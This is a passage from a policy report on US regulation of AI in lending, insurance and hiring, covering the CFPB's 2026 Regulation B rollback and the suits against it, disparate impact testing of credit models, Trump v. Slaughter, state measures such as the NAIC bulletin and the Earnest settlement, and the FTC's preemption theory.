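The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in Washington on 27 May 2026 with a California nonprofit and two companies, BLDS and SolasAI, that help lenders find and reduce bias in their models. The plaintiffs dispute the CFPB's reading of the law. They also say that the agency skipped a required panel of small businesses and did not adequately analyze costs and benefits, and that its acting director, Russell Vought, had no lawful authority to issue rules.

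The CFPB's own account gives some support to the complaint about its analysis. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, summarized that account in May in *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The CFPB expected lenders to save money but had no data to say how much, and it acknowledged that some consumers might face "greater barriers to credit". The Eighth Circuit threw out the FTC's rule on canceling subscriptions because a required analysis was missing. But the CFPB did publish an analysis of costs and benefits, so the plaintiffs have to show that it was inadequate.

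The plaintiffs didn't ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule took effect on schedule. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, Judge Beryl Howell will receive the last briefs on 12 January 2027. It also says that the losing side will probably appeal and that the case will likely reach the Supreme Court, which may be what the administration wants. On 29 October, the National Urban League and an association of Massachusetts community developers filed a second suit in Massachusetts. *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026) describes that suit as a challenge to all three changes. Neither court had ruled by early December.

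### A model with a ratio of 0.70

Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning model to decide on personal loans. It approves 60% of applicants in group A and 42% in group B. Analysts compare the two by dividing the lower rate by the higher one:

42% ÷ 60% = 0.70

A model fails a common screen if this ratio is below four-fifths, or 0.80. The screen comes from employment law. In 1978, federal agencies adopted guidelines saying they would generally treat a group's hiring rate as evidence of adverse impact if it was below four-fifths of the highest group's rate. Four-fifths of 60% is 48%, so the bank's model fails the screen.

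Fair lending analysts borrowed the screen, but neither ECOA nor Regulation B has ever included it, and failing it doesn't prove a violation. It also ignores the number of applicants. If each group has 1,000 applicants, a gap of 18 percentage points in approval rates is very unlikely to be due to chance. If each has only 50, the same rates mean 30 approvals against 21, which isn't statistically significant by the usual test. Outside home lending, Regulation B generally bars lenders from asking applicants their race, so analysts estimate it from names and addresses.

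Now suppose the bank's developers find another model with a ratio of 0.85. It predicts almost as well: if the bank makes the same number of loans, it expects 5.1% of them to default instead of 5.0%. The bank could use the new model to make the same number of loans or to make more:

| | Current model | Alternative, same number of loans | Alternative, more loans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved in group A, of 1,000 | 600 | 551 | 600 |
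| Approved in group B, of 1,000 | 420 | 469 | 510 |
| Total approved | 1,020 | 1,020 | 1,110 |
| Ratio | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.85 |

With the same number of loans, the bank has about one extra default in 1,020 under the alternative model. The table is also relevant to the CFPB's worry about racial balancing. The National Fair Housing Alliance argues that credit isn't zero-sum, because removing an unnecessary barrier lets a lender approve more people without turning anyone else away. That is true in the last column, but in the middle column 49 fewer people in group A get loans, even though the alternative model doesn't need to use anyone's race.

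Under the old Regulation B, a case would have started with the ratio of 0.70. The bank would have answered that its model met a legitimate need by predicting who will repay. The examiner could then have pointed to the alternative, and the bank would have had to explain why one extra default in about a thousand loans mattered enough to reject it.

| What an examiner could ask | Under the old regulation | Since 21 July 2026 |
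|---|---|---|
| Did the bank use race, or a stand-in for it, on purpose? | Yes | Yes |
| Why is the ratio only 0.70? | Yes, because the disparity could itself lead to a violation | Only as a possible clue to intent |
| What business need does each input serve? | Yes | Only to check whether the bank's stated reason is genuine |
| Why didn't the bank adopt the alternative? | Yes, and a poor answer could mean a violation | Only as a possible clue to intent |
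| Do rejected applicants get the true, specific reasons? | Yes | Yes |

The bank's knowledge of the disparity is not enough to prove intent. In a 1979 case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court distinguished between choosing a policy because of its effect on a group and choosing it in spite of that effect. A bank that keeps the first model to avoid one default is choosing it in spite of the disparity.

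Federal examiners had stopped asking most of these questions before July 2026. The OCC told its examiners in July 2025 to stop looking for disparate impact, one of several steps the administration took to curb fair lending supervision before the rule, as Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* notes.

The bank might now worry that the CFPB would treat an attempt to reduce disparities as intentional discrimination, a possibility that the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce raised. The CFPB signaled in response that lenders could still monitor results by group for their own compliance and business purposes. That covers measuring the ratio of 0.70, but it is less clear whether the bank could choose the second model because its ratio is 0.85.

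Other laws may still apply to the bank:

- If the loans were for homes, the Fair Housing Act would allow a disparate impact claim, as the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015. In January 2026 the housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims, but it can't repeal the Act.
- Some state laws prohibit lending practices with discriminatory effects, and state courts needn't follow the CFPB's reading of ECOA.
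- A rejected applicant can still sue under ECOA itself, though the bank's good-faith reliance on the new Regulation B may protect it from damages.

### How often a less discriminatory model exists

Nobody knows how often lenders could find a model like the second one, because their models and data are private. There are theoretical reasons to expect that they often could, since many models can predict about equally well from the same data without all rejecting the same people. Black, Koepke and colleagues (2024) argue in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that companies should have a duty to search for the fairer ones, because a developer who stops at the first accurate model has no reason to think it is the least discriminatory.

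In tests on credit data, FinRegLab and Stanford researchers reported in 2023 that automated tools could produce a range of models with smaller disparities and little loss of accuracy, and that these tools did better than removing suspect inputs. In *Operationalizing the Search for Less Discriminatory Alternatives in Fair Lending*, Gillis, Meursault and Ustun (2024) built a method for simple linear models that either finds a less discriminatory model or proves that none exists within the lender's performance limits. On real consumer finance data, they found that models could easily produce disparities that served no business purpose.

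There is less evidence from working lenders. In January 2025, shortly before the change of administration, the CFPB reported that its examiners had used open-source software on credit card lenders' scoring models, and that the results suggested less discriminatory alternatives might be available. At Upstart, an independent monitor found an alternative model with a smaller disparity for Black applicants, but the monitor and the company never agreed on how much accuracy a lender should have to give up to use such a model.

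Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas (2025) caution in *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?* that a model may look fairer on the data its developers used to find it but not on new applicants. An examiner should therefore test it on data the developers haven't used. They also argue that no formula can settle how good an alternative must be, and that the law has to rely on a standard of reasonableness. Together, the studies are good evidence that searching for a less discriminatory model is worthwhile, but they can't show that every lender with a ratio of 0.70 has overlooked a better one.

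### How a new administration reverses a rule

An executive order is the quickest way for a new administration to weaken a rule. On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directed agencies to give disparate impact enforcement a low priority and to review pending cases that relied on disparate impact, including cases under ECOA. An order can't amend a regulation or a statute, so the effects test stayed in Regulation B. But lenders had little to fear from the test once the federal officials who enforced it had been told to make it a low priority.

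Removing the text required a new rulemaking, with the same steps as adopting a rule. The CFPB published its proposal about seven months after the order and the final rule five months later, and lenders then had 90 days to prepare. The process took 454 days from the order to the effective date. This was fast, partly because the CFPB was deleting a duty and could rely mainly on a legal argument. An agency writing a detailed testing requirement for credit models would need far more evidence.

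Under the Administrative Procedure Act, an agency that changes its policy must acknowledge the change, give good reasons for it and consider those who relied on the old policy. It doesn't have to prove that the new policy is better. The CFPB said that matching the regulation to ECOA's text mattered more than any reliance on the effects test.

A new director could start another rulemaking after the 2028 election, but *Loper Bright* may prevent her from restoring the disparate impact test. Under *Chevron*, she could have called the statute ambiguous and returned to the old reading. Now, if the Supreme Court decides whether ECOA covers disparate impact or only intentional discrimination, only Congress can change the result. If the Court rules against the CFPB on procedure alone, the question would stay open and the current leadership could try again.

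Congress can also cancel a rule under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Agencies must send their final rules to Congress and GAO, and Congress can then pass a joint resolution of disapproval. Senators can't filibuster the resolution if the Senate acts within a limited period, so a simple majority is enough, but the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. The agency may not then reissue the rule in substantially the same form unless a new law authorizes it, so a canceled rule is harder to revive than one the agency repealed itself.

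The Congressional Review Act most threatens rules that an agency finishes late in a president's term. If Congress receives a rule in roughly the last 60 working days of its session, the next Congress gets a new period in which to cancel it. After the 2024 election, the cutoff fell in mid-August. The FTC published its fake reviews rule on 22 August 2024, so Congress could have canceled it in 2025 but did not. Presidents signed only one disapproval resolution before 2017, then sixteen during Trump's first term. One of the sixteen canceled the CFPB's 2013 bulletin warning car lenders about disparate impact, so the Act can reach guidance as well as rules.

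The Congressional Review Act is unlikely to help opponents of the new Regulation B. GAO received the rule on 27 April 2026, almost certainly too early for the Congress that meets in January 2027 to get a new period for reviewing it. Even if the new Democratic majorities passed a disapproval resolution, Trump could veto it.

### Trump v. Slaughter and independent agencies

Congress designed the FTC to change direction slowly. Its five commissioners serve staggered seven-year terms, no more than three may belong to one party, and the statute let the president remove them only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". In 2025 Trump fired two Democratic commissioners without citing any of these grounds, and one of them, Rebecca Slaughter, sued.

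On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 against her in *Trump v. Slaughter*. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), the Court reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to the president, so he must be able to remove anyone who exercises it for him. The Court said the FTC exercises that power when it issues binding regulations, decides cases before its own judges or sues in federal court. It overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, a 1935 decision that had upheld the same limit on removing FTC commissioners.

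The Court decided only the FTC's case, but dozens of other commissions have similar removal protections that probably can't survive the ruling. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day, the Court made an exception for the Federal Reserve, upholding the limits on removing its governors because of the institution's "distinct historical tradition". Justice Sonia Sotomayor asked in her dissent why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt. The CFPB is unaffected because the Court ruled in 2020 that presidents can remove its director at will.

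For companies, the main effect is that FTC policy can change sooner after an election. Under the old system, a new president might have to wait for a seat to open. Lina Khan, for example, spent seven months in 2021 and 2022 without a Democratic majority. A president can now remove the other party's commissioners on the first day, though the Senate still has to confirm their replacements. A new majority can then immediately drop investigations, withdraw guidance and reopen settlements like Rytr's. Repealing a rule still requires a full rulemaking, so the decision makes rules more valuable relative to everything else the FTC produces.

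Companies may also get less warning, because a commission with members from only one party is less likely to produce dissents like Ferguson's and Holyoak's. Rytr's competitors could learn from those dissents what a Republican majority would do with the order, more than a year before it acted.

Congress could slow agency action again without limiting the removal of commissioners. The Congressional Research Service suggests requiring a minimum number of commissioners, or a supermajority vote, before an agency acts. On a nearly evenly divided commission, a supermajority rule would require support from at least one member of the minority party. But it would also make it harder for the FTC to respond to a new AI harm, and the president would have to sign the bill or Congress would have to override a veto.

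### The CFPB's capacity to enforce

The CFPB has changed more since 2025 through cuts in its activity than through changes to its rules. On 1 December 2026 GAO published an audit, GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau*, with these figures:

| Measure | What happened |
|---|---|
| Staff | Fell by 679, or almost 40%, between January 2025 and July 2026 |
| Planned layoffs | 1,152 full-time positions, or 67% of the workforce, subject to litigation |
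| Examinations under way | Closed 83% |
| Enforcement cases under way | Dismissed or withdrew 57% |
| New enforcement cases | One, compared with between 8 and 56 a year in the past |

Legum, Crosby and Sims (2026) report in *Why the financial industry is running roughshod over American consumers* that the CFPB's one new case, against Synapse Financial Technologies, concerned the company's failure to account for money, not an algorithm. They put the historical average at about 29 cases a year and conclude that the CFPB "is no longer functioning". That is a fair description of its enforcement, but it goes a little too far for the agency as a whole, which was still able to repeal a 49-year-old test in 454 days.

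The CFPB told GAO that the changes would reduce regulatory burdens and respect the limits of its authority. Under its new priorities, it will also supervise companies less in states that have and use ample authority of their own, though it hasn't said which companies. It has stopped taking part in multistate examinations and left joint enforcement efforts with states.

Courts have prevented deeper cuts at the CFPB. In July 2026 a federal judge approved an agreement between the agency and its union that pauses mass layoffs until the Senate confirms a permanent director (Berry 2026, *CFPB job cuts frozen until a new director is confirmed*). Trump's nominee told senators he had an "open mind" about how many staff the agency needs (Law360, *Trump CFPB Pick Says He Has 'Open Mind' On Staffing Levels*).

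The administration also tried to cut off the CFPB's money, which comes from the Federal Reserve rather than from annual votes in Congress. It argued that the Federal Reserve had no earnings to share while it was running losses. In September a federal judge in Oregon held that the CFPB's head can't refuse to replenish the agency's funds (Law360, *Ore. Judge Rejects CFPB Funding Cutoff Theory*). *Another judge rejects Trump's attempt to halt CFPB funding* (Berry, 2026) reports that two other judges have issued similar decisions. The administration had already suspended the policy.

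Congress's 2025 cut to the CFPB's funding cap will be harder to undo. It lowered the annual maximum from 12% to 6.5% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted for inflation. Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *GAO details CFPB reorganization, funding cuts and litigation* (2026) calls this a "durable constraint". The next director could readopt the withdrawn circulars on credit denials in a day, but would have to rebuild a staff of examiners and lawyers with little more than half the former maximum budget. The circulars would probably be back in place well before most lenders were examined.

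These figures also matter for the duties that the CFPB left in place, such as giving rejected applicants specific reasons. The CFPB has brought one new case in about 18 months, on an unrelated subject, so a lender has little reason to expect scrutiny or to pay for an expensive check of its explanation software instead of a cheap one.

### Accountability and planning

Supporters of easy reversal consider it democratic. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote in *Slaughter* that officials must be removable to remain "accountable to the President, and the President to the people" (quoted in Democracy Docket's *Shattering decades of precedent, Supreme Court expands Trump's dismissal powers*). In *Trump v. Slaughter*, a commentary for the conservative Daily Signal, Smith (2026) stressed that the removal power belongs to any president, so Trump's opponents will inherit it.

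This argument is especially strong when agencies act because Congress hasn't. Congress has not voted for a policy on AI credit models, so an agency's authority to choose one depends heavily on the elected president. If the policy stayed the same whoever won, voters could in practice change it only by persuading Congress to act. Supporters of the effects test can answer that Congress chose that test in 1976, and that in this case the agency was overriding legislators.

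Before the ruling, Slaughter told NPR that it was vital for the Court to preserve the FTC's independence, according to Michigan Public's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026). Companies have a more practical reason to want stability, because a bank may use a credit model for years. ECOA allows lawsuits for up to five years, so a decision the bank makes in 2026 could come before a judge after two more presidential elections. BLDS and SolasAI told the court that they had already lost work because lenders no longer needed as much fair lending analysis. If a court or a later director restores the effects test, those lenders will have to pay for the analysis again, and they may have no records showing that they looked for a better model in the meantime.

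The law firm Husch Blackwell advises lenders to update their fair lending programs but not to "gut" them, and to keep estimating applicants' race and monitoring results, because private plaintiffs, states and the Fair Housing Act still pose risks. A lender that follows this advice will in effect keep much of the old standard. Doing so costs little for a large bank that already employs statisticians, but a small lender is more likely to do only what current federal rules require.

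The accountability argument is stronger for the CFPB's change to Regulation B than for its other actions. The agency published its reasons for the rule, took comments, gave lenders notice and now has to defend its decision in court. It closed most of its examinations without any comparable process. GAO says the CFPB didn't respond to its questions about trends and priorities in supervision, so Congress and the public have limited information about the effects. Voters who don't know the examinations have ended can't easily hold a president responsible for ending them.

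## When state and city regulators write the rules

As the CFPB pulls back from supervision, state and city regulators have more say over AI in lending. State regulators already had authority over AI in insurance, because Congress has left insurance regulation mainly to the states since 1945.

### The insurance commissioners' bulletin

The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), whose members run the state insurance departments, drafts model laws and bulletins that apply in a state only after that state adopts them. In December 2023 the commissioners approved a model bulletin on AI.

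NAIC (2023) based it on statutes against unfair trade practices, unfair handling of claims and unfairly discriminatory rates. These apply whatever method an insurer uses, so its decisions may not be "inaccurate, arbitrary, capricious, or unfairly discriminatory" just because a model made them. The regulators also expect every insurer to have a written program for AI that affects customers. Under the program, the insurer should:

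- make senior managers responsible for AI and answerable to the board;
- keep an inventory of its predictive models, with records of how it developed and uses them;
- validate its models, and retest them as necessary;
- check models and data from vendors, and seek contracts that let it audit the vendor;
- tell customers when it is using AI.

Insurers decide how strict these controls need to be, based on their own assessment of the risk to consumers. They may borrow from the AI risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that publishes voluntary standards. State examiners can ask to see the program and ask about any particular model.

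By 1 May 2026, 24 states and the District of Columbia had adopted the bulletin, according to NAIC (2026). They include Arkansas, Oklahoma and West Virginia as well as Massachusetts and New Jersey, so it has avoided much of the partisan conflict over federal AI measures. California, Colorado, New York and Texas have their own regulations or guidance.

The bulletin is still only guidance. Kathleen Birrane, then Maryland's insurance commissioner, reminded colleagues before the vote that it was "an interpretive bulletin", according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Regulators adopt AI bulletin for insurers after final debate over 'bias'*. The bulletin also gives customers no new rights against a bad decision. It defines the "adverse consumer outcomes" that insurers are supposed to prevent as decisions that already violate insurance standards.

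In the spring of 2025, Mondaq's *The Implications and Scope of the NAIC Model Bulletin* found no sign yet of significant enforcement. Twelve states have since been testing a common set of questions for examiners to ask insurers about matters such as an AI system's purpose, its data and how the insurer validates it. Florida and Louisiana joined the test without having adopted the bulletin. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) explains that insurers may now have to show how they govern AI instead of just saying that they do, although the questions are not a new law or a rating system. In September the commissioners widened the test, according to Law360's *NAIC Expands Insurer AI Evaluation Pilot To Machine Learning*.

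This works much like the federal guidance on banks' models, which was nonbinding but had force because of examiners. An insurer needs a state license and will face the same examiners again, so it has good reason to cooperate.

### Stricter rules in Colorado and New York

In 2021 Colorado passed a law against unfair discrimination by insurers that use algorithms or outside consumer data, such as credit scores, shopping habits and social media activity. The law told the insurance commissioner to write the rules. The resulting regulation took effect for life insurers in November 2023. It requires them to document how they control such data and the models that use it, keep an inventory of both, and report to the state every year. InsureReinsure's *NAIC Model Bulletin on the Use of AI Systems by Insurers* (2024) calls the regulation more prescriptive than the model bulletin. In October 2025 the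 commissioner extended the regulation to car and health insurers.

New York's insurance regulator sent insurers a circular letter in July 2024 about using AI and outside data in underwriting and pricing. An insurer should first test whether a model has a disproportionate adverse effect on a protected group. If it does, the insurer needs a legitimate, lawful and fair explanation. Even if it has one, the insurer should look for a less discriminatory alternative and document the search. These steps are close to the effects test that the CFPB later removed from Regulation B, although New York based them on state insurance law.

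Suppose a life insurer buys a model that predicts lifespan partly from shopping records, and the model raises one applicant's price by 30%. In a state that has adopted the model bulletin, the insurer should have checked the vendor and should tell her that it uses AI. In Colorado, it must also have a documented framework for using shopping records and report on it to the state. In New York, it should have tested the model for unequal effects, and it must give her the specific reasons for the higher price, including the source of the information. It can't withhold them on the grounds that the vendor's algorithm is secret. In the roughly twenty states with neither the bulletin nor a measure of their own, she has to rely on general insurance law.

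### California's rules on automated decisions

The California Privacy Protection Agency's rules, which cover several industries, took effect on 1 January 2026. Businesses that use automated technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, housing, education, health care and financial services, have until 1 January 2027 to meet the requirements for those decisions. A business must tell people before it uses the technology on them, explain on request how it reached a decision, and in many cases let them opt out. It usually doesn't have to offer an opt-out if it lets them appeal to a person with the authority to change the result.

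The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. They don't cover an employer whose managers actually review each application and can overrule the software. The new rules probably help job applicants more than people denied bank loans, who may gain little because California's privacy law exempts personal information that federal financial privacy law covers.

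In October 2025, California's civil rights regulators began applying the state's employment discrimination law to automated tools. PYMNTS's *California Tightens Scrutiny of AI Hiring Tools Amid Reports of Racial Bias* (2026) describes increasingly complex requirements for employers that screen candidates with AI.

### Old statutes and new ones

The table compares these measures with New York City's law on hiring algorithms, which the city's consumer agency enforces.

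| Measure | In effect since | Who has to follow it | Kind | Legal basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurance model bulletin | February 2024 in the first state | Insurers in 24 states and DC | Guidance | Older insurance statutes |
| New York insurance letter | July 2024 | Insurers, in underwriting and pricing | Guidance | Older insurance statutes |
| Colorado insurance regulation | November 2023 | Life insurers, later also car and health insurers | Rule | A 2021 statute on algorithms and outside data |
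| California automated decision rules | January 2026, with a year to comply | Larger businesses in most industries | Rule | A 2020 privacy initiative that ordered rules on the subject |
| New York City hiring law | July 2023 | Employers and employment agencies | City law, with agency rules | The city council's 2021 law |

Regulators who relied only on older statutes issued guidance, while the binding measures came from lawmakers or voters who had addressed algorithms directly. California's civil rights rules are an exception, but they mostly explain how an existing ban on discrimination applies to software. State agencies therefore seem to need a specific mandate before they impose new duties, much as federal agencies do.

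### The Earnest settlement

State attorneys general can also enforce older laws directly, as Massachusetts did against Earnest, a company that makes and refinances student loans. On 10 July 2025, Attorney General Andrea Joy Campbell announced that Earnest would pay $2.5 million. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which is the text of the settlement, contains these allegations:

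- Until September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model used the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college. A high rate could lower her score whatever her own record, and Black and Hispanic applicants were more likely than white ones to lose points this way.
- Until June 2023, Earnest automatically rejected noncitizens who didn't have a green card, without checking whether they could repay.
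- Employees chose reasons for a denial from a menu that left out some of the factors in the model. If the real reason was missing, they picked another one.
- Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and it designed one of them partly to replicate earlier decisions that had relied on employees' discretion.

When Earnest's software didn't give a specific reason for a denial, an employee had to supply one without knowing why the model had rejected the applicant. The CFPB had warned lenders about such notices in its two circulars on credit denials, but it withdrew both two months before the settlement.

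Earnest denied the allegations and any violation of the law. The attorney general may pass the $2.5 million on to borrowers but doesn't have to. Earnest also has to give up using the default rate and the college's rank in its models, stop rejecting people automatically for lacking a green card, and report to her office for several years. The other requirements cover much of what federal regulators used to ask lenders to do:

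| What Earnest must do | Where federal regulators stand |
|---|---|
| Test its lending models every year for compliance with fair lending law | The CFPB removed the effects test in July 2026 |
| Give specific, accurate reasons for each denial, with a way to validate them | The duty to give reasons remains, but the CFPB withdrew its explanation of how it applies to algorithms |
| Keep an inventory of models, their training data and their test results | Bank regulators loosened their guidance on models in April 2026 |
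| Have methods to ensure that it uses interpretable models | Never a general requirement |

The settlement therefore restates some duties that federal regulators have dropped and others that still apply but that regulators have stopped explaining. It also goes further than they did by requiring Earnest to maintain a model risk management policy, even though the bank guidance never applied to the company, which isn't a bank.

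Frost Brown Todd's *Disparate Impact Discrimination in AI Underwriting Alleged Against Student Loan Company* presents the case as the latest example of states acting while federal enforcement shrank. The timing fits, but Massachusetts probably opened its investigation before the federal retreat, since most of the conduct it describes had ended by 2023. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's announcement, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), also cites the office's April 2024 advisory, which said that existing state law covers AI. *Developments in Artificial Intelligence Regulation in Financial Services* (Stapleton and Bomberger, 2026) describes similar statements from New Jersey and California in January 2025.

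Gray, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Disparate Impact Lives*, read the case as proof that lenders still have to worry about disparate impact. Whether that remains true depends on the legal theory. The attorney general alleged that using the college default rate violated ECOA, and that any violation of ECOA also violated the state's consumer protection law. The new Regulation B makes that argument harder to make. But she also alleged that the practice was unfair and deceptive under state law, which the CFPB can't change. No court has ruled on either theory, because Earnest settled.

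The settlement has some effect outside Massachusetts. It bars Earnest from using the two college variables in any current or future model, which should help its applicants in other states too. *No AI Law?*, from the law firm Hudson Cook, warns other lenders that every automated stage has to comply with the law, including the early screens that reject people before a full application.

### How well companies follow New York City's hiring law

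Few of these measures have had an independent check on whether companies obey them. The best evidence comes from the City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021), which the city began enforcing in July 2023. An employer that uses a covered hiring or promotion tool must get an independent audit every year, publish a summary of the results and notify candidates. The auditor compares how often the tool selects or favorably scores people of different races and sexes. The law lets the employer keep using the tool no matter how large the differences are, though the employer can still face a discrimination case under other laws.

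In the autumn of 2023, 155 students at Cornell University looked for these audits and notices on employers' websites, as if they were applying for jobs. They spent no more than 30 minutes on each employer. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that of 391 employers, 18 had posted an audit and 13 a notice. Of the 267 that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

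These figures do not show that 95% of the employers were breaking the law, because a tool is covered only if it replaces human judgment or substantially assists it. The city defines substantial assistance narrowly, for instance as giving the tool's score more weight than any other factor. Two employers can therefore buy the same software and only one be covered. If 140 of the 267 employers used covered tools, 10% of those required to publish had done so, but if only 20 did, the figure was 70%. The researchers couldn't tell which was closer to the truth, and called this problem "null compliance".

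The study has other limits. The sample came mostly from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about warehouses or restaurants. The students didn't submit applications, so they would have missed notices that employers send only to applicants. They also searched only a few months after enforcement began. The researchers wrote to the employers to check their results, and 23 of the 26 that replied said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had chosen not to use such tools for jobs in the city, although it used them elsewhere.

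The audits that employers did publish were suspiciously good. Only nine of their 386 ratios comparing one group's results with another's were below 0.80, the usual screen for adverse impact. Yet auditors told researchers in a companion study that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail the screen, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then kept it private. Consumer Reports' *New Research* explains that a bad audit could attract a discrimination lawsuit, so an employer's lawyers may consider it safer to break the city's law than to publish the results. The fine for a continuing violation is at most $1,500 a day, or $547,500 a year, and a lawsuit can cost far more.

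More audits appeared later, but by November 2024 other researchers could find only 116 in total.

The state comptroller then examined how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes the resulting report. The comptroller called enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. It had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department agreed to most of the comptroller's recommendations.

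The comptroller's findings are stronger evidence of violations than the Cornell study, because auditors compared the documents with what the law requires. Together, the two suggest that a binding law changes little if companies can decide that it doesn't apply to them and nobody checks. California's rules could have the same weakness, because a business can avoid them by keeping a person involved in each decision. The insurance bulletin has less of this weakness because, although insurers set their own controls, examiners can demand to see them without waiting for a complaint.

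### A former FTC official in New York City

New York City may now enforce its law more seriously. Sam Levine, who ran the FTC's Bureau of Consumer Protection under Lina Khan, took over the department in early 2026. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) notes that the city has given him more money, more staff and a new research division, and that algorithmic decisions are one of his early priorities. His approach resembles Khan's at the FTC. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reports that he stressed enforcing existing laws in a speech that autumn.

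He has also met a familiar obstacle in the city's main consumer law, which bans deceptive and unconscionable practices but requires the department to complete a long rulemaking before it can challenge a practice as unconscionable. A bill introduced on 12 November would remove that requirement. The department has meanwhile proposed a rule on AI chatbots. The city needed new legislation to address personalized pricing, which no federal statute clearly covers, and the city council has passed a ban.

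### New state laws and the suits against OpenAI

State legislatures have gone further than state agencies in regulating the most advanced models. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 and will give large developers 72 hours to report such incidents. Lawmakers in both states wrote these duties themselves, so the laws do not show agencies using older statutes to fill a gap. They are evidence against the broader argument, because they leave fewer harms without an AI-specific statute.

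Levy reported in *Some States Are Forging Ahead With AI Regulations* (June 2026) that states were increasingly regulating AI, six months after President Trump had warned them not to. Their laws differ. Stapleton and Bomberger contrast Colorado's 2024 AI Act, which legislators have since revised, with the law Texas passed in 2025. In Texas, a disparate impact isn't enough by itself to show that a company intended to discriminate, which is close to the CFPB's current position on lending. A lender that operates in both Texas and Massachusetts has no single state standard to replace the old federal one.

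Older consumer laws still matter where the new statutes don't apply. On 14 October 2026, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, alleging that it had falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. Florida had filed its own suit in June. OpenAI says it has built strong protections for young users.

The theory is the same as in an FTC deception case, but the states have stronger remedies because most of their consumer laws allow repayment to consumers and penalties for a first violation. New York's attorney general has since set up a unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate potential harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

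### Whether financial rules have spread to other industries

The duty to give reasons for a decision has spread furthest. Lenders have had to explain denials since the 1970s. New York expects insurers to give reasons when they use AI, Colorado's original AI Act extended a similar duty to jobs and housing, and California will require explanations on request in several industries. In Colorado and California, the duty spread through legislators or voters rather than through companies copying the banks. Lending wasn't the only model, since employers and landlords have long had to send similar notices under the Fair Credit Reporting Act.

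Model risk management has spread less far. The Earnest settlement extended it from banks to a nonbank lender. The insurance bulletin includes many of the same controls, such as inventories, validation and checks on vendors, but the outside framework it cites is NIST's, which wasn't written for banks. Texas also gives companies a defense if they follow a NIST framework. Similar controls in two industries may therefore come from a common source.

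Statistical tests of bias have moved in the opposite direction, since the four-fifths screen came to lending from employment law.

Vendors could spread requirements from one industry to others without any new law. If insurers insist on the right to audit a company that sells them models, the vendor may find it easier to offer the same documents to its customers in retail or hiring. This is plausible, but nobody has measured it, and New York City's experience is a reason for doubt. Employers there often rent their tools from vendors, yet most of those that replied to the Cornell researchers said the law didn't apply to them.

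## When a federal agency tries to displace state AI law

The Trump administration considers the growing number of state AI laws a burden on the industry, and it first asked Congress to stop them. A budget bill included a ten-year moratorium on enforcing such laws, but the Senate voted 99–1 in July 2025 to remove it. *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* (Moriarty, 2026) reports that an attempt to put the moratorium into a defense bill also failed. President Trump then turned to federal agencies.

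### Executive Order 14365

On 11 December 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which calls for a "minimally burdensome" national policy on AI in place of fifty different state regimes. A president can't cancel a state law by order, so he gave federal officials tasks that might lead to the same result:

- The Justice Department had to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The FCC had to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, which would preempt conflicting state laws.
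- The FTC had 90 days to explain when the federal ban on deception preempts state laws that require changes to the "truthful outputs" of AI models.
- Two White House advisers had to recommend legislation that would preempt state laws at odds with the order's policy.

The order named Colorado's 2024 AI Act as a law that might force models to produce false results. That act required companies to guard against algorithmic discrimination, including disparate impact.

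Elon Musk's company xAI sued Colorado over its AI act on 9 April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. The department argued that the act violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection by forcing developers to discriminate, which is a different argument from preemption. On 27 April the court ordered Colorado's attorney general not to enforce the act, or any law amending it, until the state had finished writing rules and the court had ruled on the challenge, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). The order didn't decide whether the act was constitutional.

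Colorado's legislators replaced the act in May. They had already postponed it once under pressure from businesses, so the lawsuit probably wasn't their only reason.

### The FTC's theory of deception

The FTC missed its deadline by almost four months. It released a nine-page proposed policy statement on the "suppression of accuracy" in AI systems on 1 July 2026, two days after *Trump v. Slaughter* confirmed that the president can remove its commissioners at will. The two commissioners, both Republicans, voted for it.

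The FTC's reasoning has four steps:

1. AI companies tell the public, explicitly or by implication, that their systems aim for the best answer that technology and resources allow. The FTC cited Anthropic's description of Claude as "safe, accurate, and secure" and xAI's description of Grok as "truth-seeking".
2. Consumers rely on this when they ask about their health, money or relationships. The FTC cited a figure that they accept answers without further checking more than 90% of the time.
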